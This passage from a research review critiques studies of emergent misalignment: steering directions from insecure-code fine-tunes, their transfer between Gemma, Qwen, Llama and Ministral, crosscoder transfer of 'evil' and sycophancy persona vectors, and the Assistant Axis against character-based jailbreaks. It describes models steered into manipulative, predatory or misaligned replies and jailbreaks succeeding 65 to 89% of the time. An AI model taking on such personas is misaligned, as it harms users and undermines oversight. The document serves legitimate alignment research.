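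Harmless fine-tunes also leave such shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tunes of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, on subjects ranging from risky investments to false facts about baking cakes. The researchers averaged the difference between fine-tuned and original activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it answer unrelated requests with text resembling its training data. For example, a model asked for a joke about a physicist started to promote high-growth stocks. By analogy, a model trained only on code should acquire a direction for writing code, which is what spillover measures. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but Syed trained on insecure code alone.

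Cao and colleagues build steering vectors by the same subtraction. They note that a vector built this way need not be harmful, so they test whether adding it to an unmodified model produces harmful answers. When Syed added the direction to the original model, even code spillover increased only in Qwen.

Syed tested whether the direction reflects fine-tuning in general by training a Qwen model on secure code with the same settings. The resulting direction had an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0 standard deviations, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. Syed concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data.

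An effect size of zero for secure code is hard to believe. The direction is the difference between the two mean activations, so the distance between the means along it is the full length of that difference. For the effect size to round to 0.0, training on secure code must have moved the average activation by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, about 1,900 times less than training on insecure code did. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, training on secure code lowered the alignment score of a much larger Qwen3 model from 93 to 82, so such training can change a model noticeably. The secure-code update may not have been active when Syed recorded the activations. The activations would then be identical, which would give an effect size of zero, and a median threshold would put all 230 on one side and classify exactly half correctly.

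The control is therefore weak evidence, and it covers only one of the four families. Repeating it in all four, with spillover counts for the secure-code models, would show whether the direction is specific to insecure code, but would not distinguish malicious intent from a habit of writing bad code.

### Steering the first token

Syed steers only the last layer's output at the last prompt token. No later layer can carry the change to other positions, so it directly affects only the reply's first token. Steering affects the rest of the reply only through that token. For example, if it makes the fine-tuned model open with an ordinary word instead of a line of code, the model will often continue in prose.

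At full strength, subtracting v turns the fine-tuned model's average activation into the original model's average, so the reply begins roughly as the original model would begin it. This would also explain why adding v to the original model has so little effect. The original model may start with a token typical of code, but it generates the rest with its own weights. Syed instead takes the asymmetry as a sign that v encodes the presence of a shift caused by fine-tuning.

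Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers and required that adding a direction induce refusal. Syed's four directions all come from the last fifth, and three of them would also fail a requirement that adding the direction induce spillover. The persona features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o's middle layer can steer the model towards or away from misalignment, so they are much better evidence for a representation that the model uses.

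### Directions mapped between the four models

For the second question, Syed fitted a ridge map for each of the twelve ordered pairs of models and subtracted the mapped direction from the fine-tuned target. Spillover fell substantially in six pairs and by at most one reply in the others.

| Source and target | Fine-tuned target | Mapped direction subtracted | Controls with at least half the effect |
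|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong source or layer |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, orthogonal |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

Qwen's direction, mapped into Llama, removed 46 of Llama's spillover replies, almost as many as Llama's own direction did. But in every pair, a random control direction had at least half the effect of the mapped one, so Syed concludes that the effects are real but not specific to the mapped direction. The controls' exact effects are uncertain because Syed reports only whether each reached half the mapped direction's effect.

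The orthogonal control adds little to the random one. In Qwen's 1,536 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only 0.026 with any given direction, so making it exactly perpendicular barely changes it. When the two controls disagree, as they do from Gemma to Qwen, it is mostly because single random draws vary. Luo and colleagues point out that such random directions match the original only in length. They also use a harder comparison, drawing controls from the eight axes along which activations vary most.

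The random directions changed at most two replies in Llama when they had the length of Llama's own direction, but a random vector removed at least 23 in the comparison with Qwen's mapped direction. This is likely because the mapped vectors are much longer, since a ridge map doesn't preserve length, and any vector of that length might disrupt the first token. Alternatively, Syed may have drawn the random directions in the source model and carried them through the map, which can send many directions towards the same few axes. The mapped directions may therefore still carry information that a weaker intervention would reveal.

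A mapped direction's accuracy in separating the original target model from its fine-tuned version also poorly predicts its effect. Ministral's direction separated the two versions of Qwen with 85% accuracy but removed only one spillover reply. Qwen's direction separated the two versions of Llama with only 77% accuracy, yet it had the largest effect of all.

Gemma's direction lowered spillover in all three other models, but none of their directions lowered it in Gemma. Even Gemma's own direction removed only 21 of its spillover replies, the fewest of any model, so the imbalance may reflect Gemma's weak response to steering rather than how it represents misalignment.

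### A feature dictionary for Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models through shared features in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that converts two models' activations on the same text into one list of active features. Each shared feature has a direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using web text and ordinary chats. Of its 131,072 features, 5% are exclusive to Llama, 5% are exclusive to Qwen, and the rest are shared.

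They used this dictionary to carry persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they took the ten shared features with the highest cosines in Llama and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(Qwen) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = cos(dᵢ(Llama), v_Llama)

In the published examples, the original evil vector made Llama's responses dark and nihilistic, and the transferred vector made Qwen's manipulative and predatory. The other two vectors also had similar effects in both models.

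This map comes closer than Syed's to what the correspondence claim requires, because it matches directions using general text. But the only evidence is sample replies for one pair of models, with no misalignment rates or random vectors for comparison. The evil vector's closest features concern sadistic violence (cosine 0.35), manipulation (0.31) and attempts to bypass safety measures (0.27). Some of these features could make Qwen sound evil by themselves, even if the two models' evil vectors did not correspond. A direct check would compare the carried vector with an evil vector extracted from Qwen. The hallucination vector's two closest features concern formal writing and corporate or legal language, so it may partly represent style.

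The features reserved for one model show where the families differ. Qwen has one for Chinese government positions, and Llama has one for American exceptionalism. A second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model trained by DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-20B has a feature that controls refusals of requests for copyrighted text, a behaviour the Qwen model does not share. Steering along this feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

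However, both Llama's and Qwen's reserved sets also contain many features for violence and hacking, although the two models refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but they also acknowledge that many of the features in these sets may be false positives. A simpler explanation may be that the design reserves about 6,550 features for each model whether or not there are that many real differences, so concepts the models share can end up in the reserved sets.

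### The assistant axis

The closest agreement between families concerns the default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, and averaged each model's activations over its replies to get one vector per character. They found the axes along which these vectors vary most. In each model, the first axis runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant lies close to the reviewer and consultant end.

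To compare models without a map, they measured the cosine between each character's vector and each axis, which gives every model a list of scores for the same characters. For the first axis, these lists had a correlation above 0.92 in all three pairs of models. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs with Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost zero for pairs with Gemma.

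These figures show that the models arrange characters in a similar order, but not that they compute that order in the same way. The vectors also reflect the wording of the replies, and a bard's replies are worded differently from a reviewer's whichever model writes them. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model on the chat model's replies and found nearly identical axes in the two models. This is consistent with the axes originating in pretraining, but they could also match because both models were given the same text.

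The direction from the average character to the default assistant, called the Assistant Axis, closely follows the first axis. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on other identities. Steering towards it reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a character. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from falling below a typical level on the axis cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on four ability tests.

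Even so, this axis is not a misalignment direction. Angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful replies when playing demons. A model's position on the axis after one turn correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful replies in the next, explaining 15 to 27% of the variance. Leaving the assistant role seems to make harmful replies possible, with their likelihood depending on the new character. The model families may therefore share an assistant direction even if their directions for malice differ.

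### Comparison with refusal

The evidence for refusal is stronger on both questions. Researchers have found refusal directions in dozens of models and tested them on actual refusals. In a test of transfer between models, Bosco and Srinivasan found that rotated refusal directions had much larger effects in Falcon-Mamba than random directions carried through the same map. But transfer is uneven. Sudakov and colleagues found that a Llama refusal vector worked much better in other Llama models than in Qwen models.

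Differences between the tests explain part of the gap. Syed's models are small, the intervention reaches only the first token, and the count measures code. The mapping tasks also differ. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, so the data contained the contrast they wanted to transfer. Fine-tuning shifts activations by nearly the same amount on every prompt, and data from the original models alone does not contain that shift. A map fitted only on that data may therefore not learn how to transfer it. The failed controls in Syed's study are thus weak evidence that misalignment is less similar across families than refusal is.

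Other differences may be real. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse, often with the same stock phrases, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect that varies with the model and the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* fine-tuned the same OLMo model on insecure code and on medical advice, and found that removing the insecure-code direction made the medical-advice version more misaligned. If the two directions differ that much within one model, there may be no general misalignment direction to transfer to another.

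Bad advice would be a better starting point than insecure code for testing whether misalignment directions transfer between model families, because fine-tunes of the same model on bad advice usually yield similar directions. Researchers could train a Llama and a Qwen model on the same harmful medical answers, estimate a direction in the middle layers of each, and use unrelated text to fit a map between the two models' activations. They would then use the map to transfer one model's direction to the other, compare its effect with that of random directions that change the target model's output by the same amount, and have a judge rate the answers for harm.
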